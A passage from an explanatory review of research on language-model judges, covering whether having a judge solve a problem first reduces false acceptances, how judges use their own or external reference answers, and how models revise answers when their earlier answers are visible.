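The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the problems without seeing a candidate answer, so Zhou puts the ceiling at 7%. The true ceiling may be slightly higher, because the questions that the candidate gets wrong tend to be harder. If the 93% covers the whole test set, the judge was right on 97% of the fifth of the problems that the candidate solved and therefore on about 92% of the rest, which makes the ceiling about 8%. The measured rate is only 1.0% because the two models seldom make the same mistake. At these rates, when both are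 wrong, their answers match about one time in eight.

The inequality holds for any judge that accepts only answers that match its own, as long as *s* is the accuracy of the answers it gives while judging. If the judge's answer is independent of the candidate, the judge is equally accurate whether or not it sees one, so a tester can measure *s* without showing it a candidate and still get the right ceiling.

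A judge that accepts more wrong answers than this ceiling allows must be solving the problems less accurately when it can see the candidate answer. Suppose a judge gets 7% of the questions wrong by itself but accepts 30% of the wrong candidates under the matching rule. It must have given the same wrong answer as the candidate on that 30%, and it would have gotten at most 7 points of those wrong by itself. So on at least 23% of the questions, the candidate must have led it to a wrong answer it would not otherwise have given.

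The test can show that a judge isn't independent, but a rate below the ceiling doesn't show that it is. A judge that solves half the questions by itself has a ceiling of 50%. It could copy the candidate's wrong answer on 30% of the questions and still pass the test.

Zhou also expresses the excess as an amount of information. Let Δ be the false acceptance rate minus the ceiling. This can't be larger than the average difference between two probability distributions: the answers the judge gives when it sees a particular candidate, and the answers it gives to the same question averaged over candidates. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts that difference into information:

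information about the candidate in the judge's answer ≥ 2Δ² nats

For the recompute prompt, Δ is 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, which gives 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). That is slightly more than the one bit a yes-or-no answer can carry.

However, this calculation assumes that the recompute judge solved the problem and accepted only a matching answer. In fact, it scored each candidate from 0 to 1 and passed those that scored at least 0.5. The judge might have found the correct answer and still been lenient. It might also never have worked out an answer, in which case the candidate had no solution to influence. The 71.9% shows that the judge didn't both solve the problem independently and accept only matching answers, but not which of these things went wrong.

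### How much of the effect comes from answering first

The recompute prompt and the answer-first prompt differ in whether the judge commits to an answer first and in the rule for accepting a candidate, though Zhou describes the first as the only difference. The experiment tested only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effects of these changes.

| | Judge scores the candidate | Candidate passes only if the final answers match |
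|---|---|---|
| **Judge need not write its own answer first** | 71.9% of wrong answers accepted | Not tested |
| **Judge writes its own answer first** | Not tested | 1.2% of wrong answers accepted |

To fill the lower left cell, the judge would write its own answer and then score the candidate as before. To fill the upper right cell, it would score the candidate and then write its own answer, and a program would compare that answer with the candidate and ignore the score.

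Zhou reports that when the judge could see the candidate answer, its own written answer was correct 97% of the time, so it was wrong on about 4 of the 128 questions. Under the matching rule, a judge that had written a correct answer always rejected a wrong candidate. It could therefore have accepted at most about 4 of the roughly 90 wrong candidates, or about 4%.

In the experiment, a visible wrong answer therefore rarely spoiled the judge's own solution, so it is less likely that the recompute judge failed because the candidate answer corrupted its working. A simpler explanation is that the judge often didn't try to solve the problem itself.

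The response format may have given the judge little opportunity to work out its own answer before grading. In the ordinary prompt, Zhou already instructed the judge to solve the problem independently when it had no answer key. But the judge had to return only a JSON object, which is a set of labelled fields, and Zhou capped the reply at 256 tokens. The prompt listed the score first and the explanation last, so a judge that filled in the fields in that order would give its score before writing any reasoning. The recompute prompt added an instruction to the ordinary prompt and seems to have kept the same format.

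In the runs with Gemma's answers, the judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer had its reasoning mode switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored candidates had a limit of 256. Some of the improvement in those runs could therefore come from the extra reasoning, regardless of which answer the judge saw first.

Gozel found nine default prompts and treats them as the version that Zhou showed to be ineffective, which had a false acceptance rate of 71.9%. But that rate may not apply to prompts that let the judge reason at length if it came largely from a format that left no room to work through the problem. In the 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, telling the judge to solve the question first cut the failures by more than half, even though it could see the candidate answers.

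Testers could check what a judge did by reading its replies. *Variation in Verification* (2025) includes a prompt for labelling whether a judge worked out its own solution or only inspected the candidate's reasoning. A judge that only points out an unsupported step has inspected the reasoning, while one that states what the correct result should be has produced at least part of a solution. These labels would help show whether a judge told to recompute the answer had ignored the instruction or had tried to follow it and been misled.

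Zhou's code experiment comes closest to testing the effect of answering first without the matching rule, because the judge sketched a solution and then still scored the candidate. The 8B judge's excess fell by 40% on code, whereas false acceptances almost disappeared on maths. The matching rule may therefore explain much of the improvement on maths. The two results are hard to compare, though, because the coding problems were harder and the judge's own solutions were more often wrong. The judge also had up to 24,576 extra tokens to write its solution.

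Wrong answers were unusually common in the maths setting because Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer with its reasoning switched off, which held its accuracy at about 20%. With reasoning on, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 84% before training. After training, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true accuracy by 9 points with reasoning on and by 74 points with it off. With reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them.

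All these results come from one researcher and from judges with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Gozel, also working alone, tested a much larger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on programs that merge overlapping intervals. Another model wrote 96 programs in each of two runs, using a score that combined visible tests with the judge's opinion to improve them. Under a standard judge setting, 90 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored highly but failed hidden tests. When Opus first wrote its own solution and compared the programs with it, no program in either run scored highly but failed hidden tests.

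This result depends on very few solutions, because Opus solved the task only once per run and compared all 96 programs with that solution. When Gozel separately asked Opus to solve the same task three times, it succeeded once, so a different attempt could have given the judge a wrong solution to compare against. On another task, where Opus's solution was wrong, answering first made the results worse.

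### Judges trained to solve problems

Training might teach a judge to use its problem-solving ability without a special prompt. Several research groups have tried to train judges to do this, but their experiments mostly test other parts of the training and keep the order of answering and grading fixed.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained Gemma models on correct solutions to problems as well as on verdicts about candidate solutions. At test time, the judge reads the candidate, checks it step by step and then gives a verdict, without first committing to its own final answer. Zhou describes these models as judges trained to solve before they judge, which fits their training better than their use at test time.

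In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The candidate charged $8 for the pair because it overlooked the word "each". The judge stopped at that step and calculated that the pair should cost $16. The judge solved this part itself, but only after reading the candidate's version.

To test what the solving examples contributed, the researchers trained some judges without them. Those judges were worse on every task, so learning to solve problems can improve a judge even if it never answers before grading. Adding too many solving examples, however, also reduced accuracy. In another comparison, the judges learned from explanations written by a model. They learned more when that model had a correct solution in view as it wrote, even though the judges had no such solution at test time.

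In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama judges by rewarding correct verdicts. During training, the judges began to write their own reference answers and compare the candidates with them, although the reward didn't require this. The researchers list this among the behaviours that improve judgement, along with setting out criteria and rechecking the candidates.

Their ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time, varied the rewards and the opening prompt, mostly with little effect. On pairs of answers with known correctness, for instance, the 8B judge scored 59.2% with the main prompt and 58.9% with one that told it to plan its evaluation first. No version prevented the judge from writing a reference answer, so the ablations don't show whether writing one helps. The reference answers may have improved the judge's verdicts, or they may simply have accompanied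 longer reasoning.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes solving the problem an explicit step for reasoning tasks. Its judge first classifies each request as reasoning or chat. For reasoning tasks, the judge sees both candidate answers in the prompt, writes its own solution in a marked field, and then refers to that solution when it compares the candidates. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria instead. The table shows how successive changes affected a 32B judge on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of paired answers for testing judges.

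| Version of the judge | Accuracy on reasoning |
|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% |
| Trained by rewarding correct verdicts | 94.4% |
| Same, with an instruction to write criteria | 94.2% |
| Same, with requests also sorted by type | 96.3% |
| Full version, which first learned from stronger models' reasoning | 95.2% |

Rewarding correct verdicts added 8 points, and the later changes added at most 2 more. No row adds the solve-first step by itself, so those 2 points may have another cause. The judge in the second row could also have been solving the problems in its reasoning without being told to.

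In the most relevant ablation, from *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested several judges on pairs of answers. On questions the judges could solve themselves, they misjudged between 15% and 35% of the pairs. When the prompt included the correct answer, all of the judges reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers attribute much of the problem to models solving questions less well while judging than when only solving them. This agrees with GPT-4's mistake on the bookshop problem but contrasts with Zhou's finding that a visible candidate did little harm to the judge's own answer.

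Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before its verdict, with half the reward for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. For training questions with no single correct answer, such as requests for creative writing, a separate model scored the judge's own answer and both candidates. The judge received the solving reward if its answer's score was closer to the better candidate's score than to the worse one's.

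This training reduced the share of solvable questions that the judge misjudged by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when only the verdict earned a reward. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. The comparison suggests that rewarding good solutions makes a judge better at using what it knows. But the judge could see both candidates while it wrote its solution, and the comparison didn't test a different order, so it can't show how much the judge would have gained from solving the question before seeing them.

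## When the judge's own answer is wrong

When a judge grades candidate answers by comparing them with its own, its own answer will sometimes be wrong. On the harder version of the bus problem, a judge that answered 17 will reject a correct 11 and accept another model's 17. Whether the judge should rely on its own answer depends on how often that answer is right and how well the judge would grade without it.

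Lin and colleagues studied this with eleven judges from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families on 21 subtasks of 100 questions each. Fourteen subtasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Of the rest, three were sets of school maths problems and four were dialogue tasks. Three other models, Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, each answered every question, so each judge graded 300 answers per subtask.

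### Giving judges their earlier answers as a reference

Each judge first answered every question in a separate call, then graded the candidates under two prompts. Under the ordinary prompt for maths and multiple-choice questions, the judge had to solve the question step by step, compare its result with the candidate's final answer, and accept or reject the candidate. The other prompt added the judge's earlier answer as a "reference answer". In the researchers' example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. The prompt includes the judge's earlier answer, 17, as the reference and 11 as the candidate answer. The judge must solve the problem again and compare its new result with both.

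Since both prompts ask for a solution, the comparison measures the effect of adding a reference solution that the judge wrote in an earlier call. In the second prompt, the judge isn't told that it wrote the reference or that the reference might be wrong. No judge received another model's answer as the reference, so the experiment can't show whether authorship mattered.

The researchers asked whether a judge that can answer a question is more likely to grade other answers to it correctly. A simple correlation would be misleading because, as noted earlier, these judges accept too many answers and so look most accurate on the easier questions that they also solve. Partial correlation adjusts for whether the candidate was correct. For each question, let *G* be 1 if the judge answered correctly, *J* be 1 if its verdict was correct, and *A* be 1 if the candidate was correct. Each is otherwise 0.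 If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of them, then

partial correlation of *G* and *J* = [*r*(*G*,*J*) − *r*(*G*,*A*) × *r*(*J*,*A*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*G*,*A*)²)(1 − *r*(*J*,*A*)²)]

For example, if *r*(*G*,*J*) is 0.4, *r*(*G*,*A*) is 0.4 and *r*(*J*,*A*) is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.2 / 0.79, or about 0.25. The candidate's correctness would explain much of the original 0.4.

The paper features eleven judges and three tasks, which give 33 judge-task pairs. Under the ordinary prompt, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. When the judge had its earlier answer as a reference, 22 exceeded 0.5. The table shows averages over the judges, calculated from the study's figures. GSM8K is one of the maths sets, and MT-Bench Writing is one of the dialogue tasks.

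| Task | Ordinary prompt | Own answer as reference | Judges above 0.5 with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.47 | 3 of 11 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.23 | 0.53 | 9 of 11 |
| MT-Bench Writing | 0.28 | 0.79 | 10 of 11 |

The low figures under the ordinary prompt are surprising, because that prompt already told the judge to solve the question. The judge may have skipped that step, or it may have reached a different answer when it could see the candidate's working. The GSM8K figures are the least reliable because the stronger judges got very few of those problems wrong. On one of the other maths sets, Mistral Medium 3 made no mistakes, so there was nothing to correlate and the researchers recorded its partial correlation as 0.

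The reference made judges much better at catching errors on questions they had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, their scores on wrong candidate answers to these questions ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 under the ordinary prompt and from 0.78 to 0.97 with the reference. The paper calls these scores F1 in its text and accuracy in its figure captions. They can't be F1 as the paper defines it, because that formula counts correct answers that the judge accepts, and this group contains no correct answers. If they are accuracies, the judges accepted 25% to 54% of the wrong answers under the ordinary prompt and 3% to 22% with the reference.

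The reference made the judges' grading worse on questions they had answered wrongly. Lin and colleagues explain that a judge with a faulty reference may penalise correct answers that differ from it. They therefore recommend the method only for judges that answer most questions in the subject correctly.

### What a higher correlation measures

The partial correlation measures how closely the judge's correct verdicts go with its own correct answers, and it can rise while the judge's accuracy falls. In an invented example, a judge solves 50 of 100 questions, and half the candidate answers are correct in both the solved and the unsolved group. Without a reference, the judge gives 35 correct verdicts in each group, so its accuracy is 70% and the correlation is 0. With its own answer as the reference, it gives 50 correct verdicts in the solved group and 10 in the unsolved group, with the 10 split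 equally between correct and incorrect candidate answers. Its accuracy falls to 60%, but the correlation rises to 0.82.

The increase Lin and colleagues found is good evidence that judges relied on the answer in the prompt. The researchers also present this increase as a practical advantage, because a developer could choose a judge by checking how well it answers questions, without testing its grading separately. That would work if the judge's mistakes affected its verdicts as reliably as its knowledge does, but a predictable judge isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

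The dialogue results need even more caution because the judge's "own answer" was itself a verdict. The judge first read two assistants' responses and decided which was better, or declared a tie. It then saw another model's decision about the same pair and had to say whether that decision was correct, with human preferences as the standard. When the researchers added the judge's own answer as a reference, the judge saw its earlier decision on the same comparison.

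A judge could do this second task by checking whether the two decisions matched. Suppose the judge agrees with the human preference on 70% of comparisons and the other model does so on 60%, independently, and that when both are wrong they choose the same wrong option 70% of the time. A judge that only checked for a match would then have a partial correlation of about 0.92. The highest figure in the study was 0.93, for Llama 3.1 405B on MT-Bench Writing, and three other judges scored between 0.87 and 0.91 on that task. The judges could therefore have produced these figures by repeating their earlier decisions, without assessing the responses again.

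### How accurate the judge has to be

On MMLU-Pro, judges that answered more than about 50% of the questions correctly themselves did better overall with the reference than without it. Lin and colleagues stress that this threshold will differ between datasets. The threshold comes from comparing eleven models, so it may also reflect other differences between them.

The overall measure here is F1, which combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts:

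F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 gives no direct credit for rejecting a wrong answer. It also depends heavily on the share of candidates that are correct. A judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.95 if 90% of the candidates are correct, but only 0.40 if 25% are.

A hypothetical example shows where a threshold comes from. Suppose 60% of candidate answers are correct. One judge accepts answers that look plausible, so it accepts 95% of the correct ones and rejects 50% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

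Another judge solves each question and accepts only answers that match its own. When it solves the question correctly, its verdict is always correct, assuming each question has one right answer. When it makes a mistake, it wrongly rejects every correct candidate but still rejects any wrong candidate whose answer differs from its own. Let *s* be its solve accuracy, *a* the candidates' accuracy, and *m* the share of cases where both are wrong in which they give the same wrong answer. If their mistakes fall on unrelated questions, then

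accuracy of the matching judge = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

With *a* at 60% and *m* at 30%, the last two terms multiply to 0.28. A judge that solves 90% of the questions then grades 92.8% of the candidates correctly, compared with 77% for the plausibility judge. If it solves only 50% of the questions, it grades 64% of the candidates correctly. The two methods are equally accurate when *s* + 0.28(1 − *s*) = 0.77, which means the judge solves about 68% of the questions.

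This break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change to the example | Accuracy of the plausibility judge | Break-even solve accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.68 |
| 30% of candidates are correct | 63.5% | 0.28 |
| 80% of candidates are correct | 86% | 0.84 |
| Plausibility judge accepts 20% of wrong answers | 89% | 0.85 |
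| Judge and candidate share 60% of their mistakes | 77% | 0.73 |

Having the judge answer first is easier to justify the more often the candidates are wrong, because a judge that rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason still gives the correct verdict. When the candidates are strong, most of the answers it rejects for a bad reason are right. Answering first also helps less if the judge is already good at spotting errors without it. Shared mistakes raise the threshold, but in this example they matter less than the candidates' accuracy.

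Real questions vary in difficulty, which also changes the break-even point. If 60% of candidates are correct overall but only 40% are correct on the questions the judge gets wrong, the break-even point falls from 0.68 to 0.60. The judge then makes fewer false rejections, because most candidates are also wrong on those questions.

The break-even point also depends on the score. If the original example used F1 instead of accuracy, the break-even point would be 0.75, because many of the matching judge's correct verdicts are rejections, which F1 doesn't count. A developer therefore can't apply the 50% solve-accuracy threshold from MMLU-Pro to another task, or even to the same task with a different score.

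At the break-even point, the two judges make the same number of errors, but of different kinds. The plausibility judge has a false acceptance rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 5%. The matching judge's rates are about 10% and 32%. On a benchmark where 60% of the candidates are correct, the plausibility judge would pass 77% of them and the matching judge 45%. A developer who uses verdicts as a training reward may prefer the matching judge, because it rewards fewer wrong answers. The matching judge's false rejections, which Zhou's ceiling doesn't limit, are a serious problem when it is used to measure a model better than itself.

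### Using a reference from outside

If the judge's own answer is unreliable, a developer can supply a better one. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) gave judges the question, the candidate answer and the dataset's reference answer. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5 each answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, and each model then judged every answer. Three graduate students graded the same answers with the same references.

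The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the CAPA measure described earlier. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a judge and a person agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

Llama's agreement reached a kappa of 0.93 when it judged GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and Llama had a kappa of 0.74 on its own answers there. By majority vote, the three judges passed 48% of these answers, while the students passed 55%. On the other two datasets, the judges' pass rates were within 3 percentage points of the students'. The judges did not pass more of any model's answers than the students did on any dataset.

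These judges could apply an answer key fairly well. But every judge in this comparison had the key, and the agreement figures combine questions the judge could answer on its own and questions it couldn't. The figures therefore don't show how much the key helped when the judge would otherwise have been wrong.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, separated those questions. They worked with business and finance experts to write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark. The MT-Bench reference answers came from GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 made a sign error while calculating the area of a triangle, got 0 instead of 3, and concluded that the corners lay on a straight line.

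The researchers corrected these references, then had six models answer all 200 questions. Three annotators with finance degrees graded each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers removed the 13% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, then tested five of the models as judges. They gave the judge either no reference, its own answer or the human-written answer. Each judge reasoned before giving its verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts.

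The table gives kappa for three judges grading single answers. The 95% intervals for the separate groups extend between 0.06 and 0.12 either side.

| Judge | Questions | No reference | Own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| | Judge answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | Judge answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | All | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
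| | Judge answered correctly | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | Judge answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | All | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| | Judge answered correctly | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | Judge answered wrongly | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The human-written answer helped most on questions the judge had answered wrongly. On these questions, it raised GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators from 0.21 to 0.67, about the same as GPT-4o's overall agreement with that reference. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference raised agreement only to 0.24. The researchers also report that in pairwise comparison, where each pair had one correct and one incorrect response, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.14 when it used its own answers as references on questions it couldn't answer.

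The results for Phi-4 show how an overall score can mislead. Its own answer raised overall agreement from 0.27 to 0.47, but agreement hardly changed within either group of questions. The likely reason is that other models tend to get the same questions right and wrong as Phi-4. A judge that uses its own answer will therefore accept more answers on the easier questions and reject more on the harder ones. This improves overall agreement even if the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same question.

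On questions the judge had answered wrongly, using its own answer as a reference didn't reduce kappa for any of the three judges in the table, though kappa fell slightly for a fourth, Yi 1.5 34B, from 0.26 to 0.21. Lin and colleagues, however, found worse grading on such questions. Different measures could explain the different results. If a judge goes from accepting almost every answer to rejecting almost every answer, its accuracy may fall when many of the answers are correct, but its kappa will be near zero both times. The two studies also used different questions and judges.

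A weaker judge can outperform a stronger one if it has a better reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the annotators more closely when given human-written answers than GPT-4o did when using its own. The annotators had also seen the human-written answers, which may have increased their agreement with judges that were given the same answers. That probably explains only part of the improvement, because most questions had a definite answer.

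The reference doesn't have to come from a person. When Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct as references, human-written references lost most of their advantage, so correctness seems to matter more than authorship. But the researchers warn that a model's own references, even verified ones, may strengthen its preference for its own responses. On average, judges accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers under every type of reference. The gap was particularly large when judges had their own reference or none.

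The researchers edited the human-written reference answers so that each contained an error that changed the final result. Judges given these references rejected many correct responses, though in a few cases a judge noticed the error and overruled the reference. References taken from unrelated questions didn't cause these rejections, probably because a judge can easily see that they don't apply. A reference with a small error can therefore do more harm than an irrelevant one.

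### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

A judge's own knowledge protects it from a faulty reference only if it overrides the reference, but a judge that does so freely may also ignore correct references. The experiment by Lee and colleagues described earlier, in which judges had to grade by false references, shows how far judges defer to the reference. The researchers took about 1,000 questions from each of three sets of factual questions and about 450 from a fourth. For each question, they wrote one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the false replacement. Thirteen judges graded both candidates against each reference.

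The table shows results on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type. A judge that only followed the reference would accept 100% of answers in the first column of figures and 0% in the second. A judge that knew the correct answer and relied only on that knowledge would do the opposite.

| Judge | Accepts the false answer that matches the reference | Accepts the correct answer that contradicts the reference |
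|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 98.2% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 7.4% |

GPT-4o seems to have accepted an answer only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. It rejected most of the false answers that matched the reference, as a judge relying on its own knowledge would, but it also rejected most of the correct answers because they contradicted the reference. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on their own knowledge and disregard the reference, which fits only the first of these results.

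A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, did almost the reverse on science questions. It accepted 93% of the false answers that matched the reference and 76% of the correct answers that contradicted it. It usually accepted an answer if either the reference or its own knowledge supported it. Measured against the reference, Qwen3-4B's errors are mostly false acceptances, while the other judge's are mostly false rejections. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference.

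Judges followed the reference less when their own belief was probably stronger. Accuracy fell further when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and further on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones. The researchers also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. In all 50, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge instead of the reference. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the false reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o's reasoning gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and it rejected the candidate that matched the reference.

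Larger models didn't consistently follow the reference more closely, but some reasoning models did. On science questions with random references, accuracy fell by 49.3 points for Qwen3-30B and by 13.8 for its reasoning version. The researchers say that the weakness persists in more capable models, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset, with either random or plausible false references.

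Another part of the experiment is closer to the case of a judge that is wrong. It used questions on which the judge's own answer disagreed with the original reference. The judges graded about as accurately by the original reference as they did when their own answer replaced it. So a judge can follow a reference that differs from its own answer, at least when that reference is plausible. But some of these disagreements may have been between two acceptable answers. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" to a question about the separation of church and state where the dataset had "separationism".

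This fits the improvement that Krumdick and colleagues found when they gave judges correct references on questions the judges had missed, and it helps explain why their edited references did so much damage. A finance solution with one altered step is much easier to believe than an answer that names Bing Russell as the villain of *The Jungle Book*. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the answers that matched a plausible false reference and 26.8% of those that matched a random one.

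The more closely a judge follows the reference answer, the more the reference's accuracy matters. On NQ-Open, GPT-5 rejected 97.0% of the correct answers that contradicted a plausible but false reference. It was following its instructions, but if a benchmark's references contained similar errors, it would reject nearly every correct answer to the affected questions. A judge that sometimes overrules the reference would avoid some of those false rejections, but it would also misgrade answers when the reference is right and the judge is wrong.

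Someone therefore has to check the references, which is hard at the frontier because few people can answer the questions. One way to reduce this work is to check a small sample by hand and use it to correct the bias in a large number of automatic verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of hand-checked answers needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 hand-checked answers without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.

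## Leaving the judge's earlier answer in the conversation

A judge's own answer can also influence its verdict when nobody presents that answer as a reference. For example, the judge may have already told a user that the answer to a question is 17 when the user asks it to grade a colleague's answer of 11.

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that separate the user's turns from its own. Researchers can therefore remove an answer from the model's turn, move it to the user's turn, or insert an answer the model never gave. Most experiments of this kind test whether a model revises its own answer or how it rates its own work. These tasks are similar to judging someone else's answer, but not identical to it.

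### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, about the latitudes of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the right one, which kept accuracy at about 75%. A second prompt then let Gemma keep or change its answer. The conversation either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx".

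The second prompt also described a fictitious adviser, presented as another language model. The researchers set its stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and its answer to the same option as Gemma's, the opposite option, or "xx", meaning no advice. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations.

On average, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it couldn't see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. The table shows the three kinds of advice separately. The 12% figure is calculated from the study's averages. The last two columns show how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal level, which the next part explains.

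| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Confidence against the ideal, hidden | Confidence against the ideal, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | about 0% | 0% | +5 points | +9 points |
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0 points | +21 points |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |

The middle row gives the clearest comparison because Gemma received no new information between its two answers. It sometimes changed its answer when it couldn't see the first one, because of random sampling and small differences between the prompts, but never when it could. Most of the overall gap comes from the bottom row, where Gemma changed its answer less than half as often when the first one was visible.

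Larger models also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible to them. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the rate of change fell from 42.6% to 18.1%. Seeing its own answer reduced GPT-4o's rate from 35.2% to 0.7% when it received no advice, but only from 87.9% to 83.8% when the adviser disagreed.

To test whether Gemma just copied the visible answer without rereading the question, the researchers used a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two. When they replaced its visible answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it must have been using the question as well. It still kept the planted error in about a quarter of trials, although the advice may have caused some of these errors.

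### Confidence and the ideal observer

Before a model writes "a" or "b", it gives each option a raw score called a logit. Kumaran and colleagues turned these scores into confidence with the usual formula:

confidence in option *i* = e^(*x*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*x*ⱼ/τ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the logit for option *i*, and τ is a temperature. Raising τ makes the model's confidence less extreme. The researchers set τ to 3.3, the value that best matched Gemma's confidence to its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. If the two logits differ by 3.3, the model's confidence in the option with the higher logit is 73%, compared with 96% without the adjustment.

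This method records the model's initial confidence without adding anything to the conversation. In the hidden condition, Gemma answered the second time with no record of its first choice or its confidence in it. Researchers can't do this with people, who remember what they chose.

The researchers compared Gemma's final confidence with that of an ideal observer, who starts with the same initial confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the initial confidence in the first answer and *q* the adviser's stated accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the ideal final confidence is

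*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

If *p* is 80% and *q* is 70%, disagreement should lower confidence to 63%. If the adviser agrees, *q* and 1 − *q* swap places, and confidence should rise to 90%.

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times the ideal amount, while agreement raised it by about 1.1 times. In the example, a drop 2.6 times the ideal size would take Gemma's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch when it should have kept its answer.

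An ideal observer keeps its answer whenever its initial confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma kept its answer more often than not only if its initial confidence was above about 96%. When the adviser was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, the threshold was still 77%.

Seeing its earlier answer made Gemma too confident when there was no advice. When the adviser disagreed, this boost countered Gemma's overreaction, so its confidence ended 9 points above the ideal instead of 30 points below it. Gemma still overreacted, because disagreement had twice the ideal effect after the researchers subtracted the boost.

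These results show how readily Gemma changed its answers, but not whether the changes were improvements. The adviser's "100% accuracy" was fictitious, and when it disagreed with Gemma it was usually wrong, because Gemma's first answer was usually right. Still, switching would have been reasonable taking the prompt at face value.

### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

Gemma may have kept its visible answer because it was committed to its own answer, or because any visible answer would have had the same effect. To separate these explanations, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not significant. If any visible answer had the same effect, Gemma should have changed the answer less often when it was visible,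 so the result supports commitment.

The new prompt also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt contained no such statement about Gemma's own answer, so some of the difference could come from doubt about the answer's reliability. A cleaner test would give the same information about accuracy in both versions and change only the author.

Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it more likely to abandon its current answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had seven models write arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question, and if it was right, it was shown one of its own arguments for a wrong option. The models switched to a wrong answer in 48.7% of cases on average when the prompt didn't mention an author, and in 55.7% when it said that the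 model had produced the argument in an earlier session. The increase ranged from 0.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, which already switched 97.3% of the time, to 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

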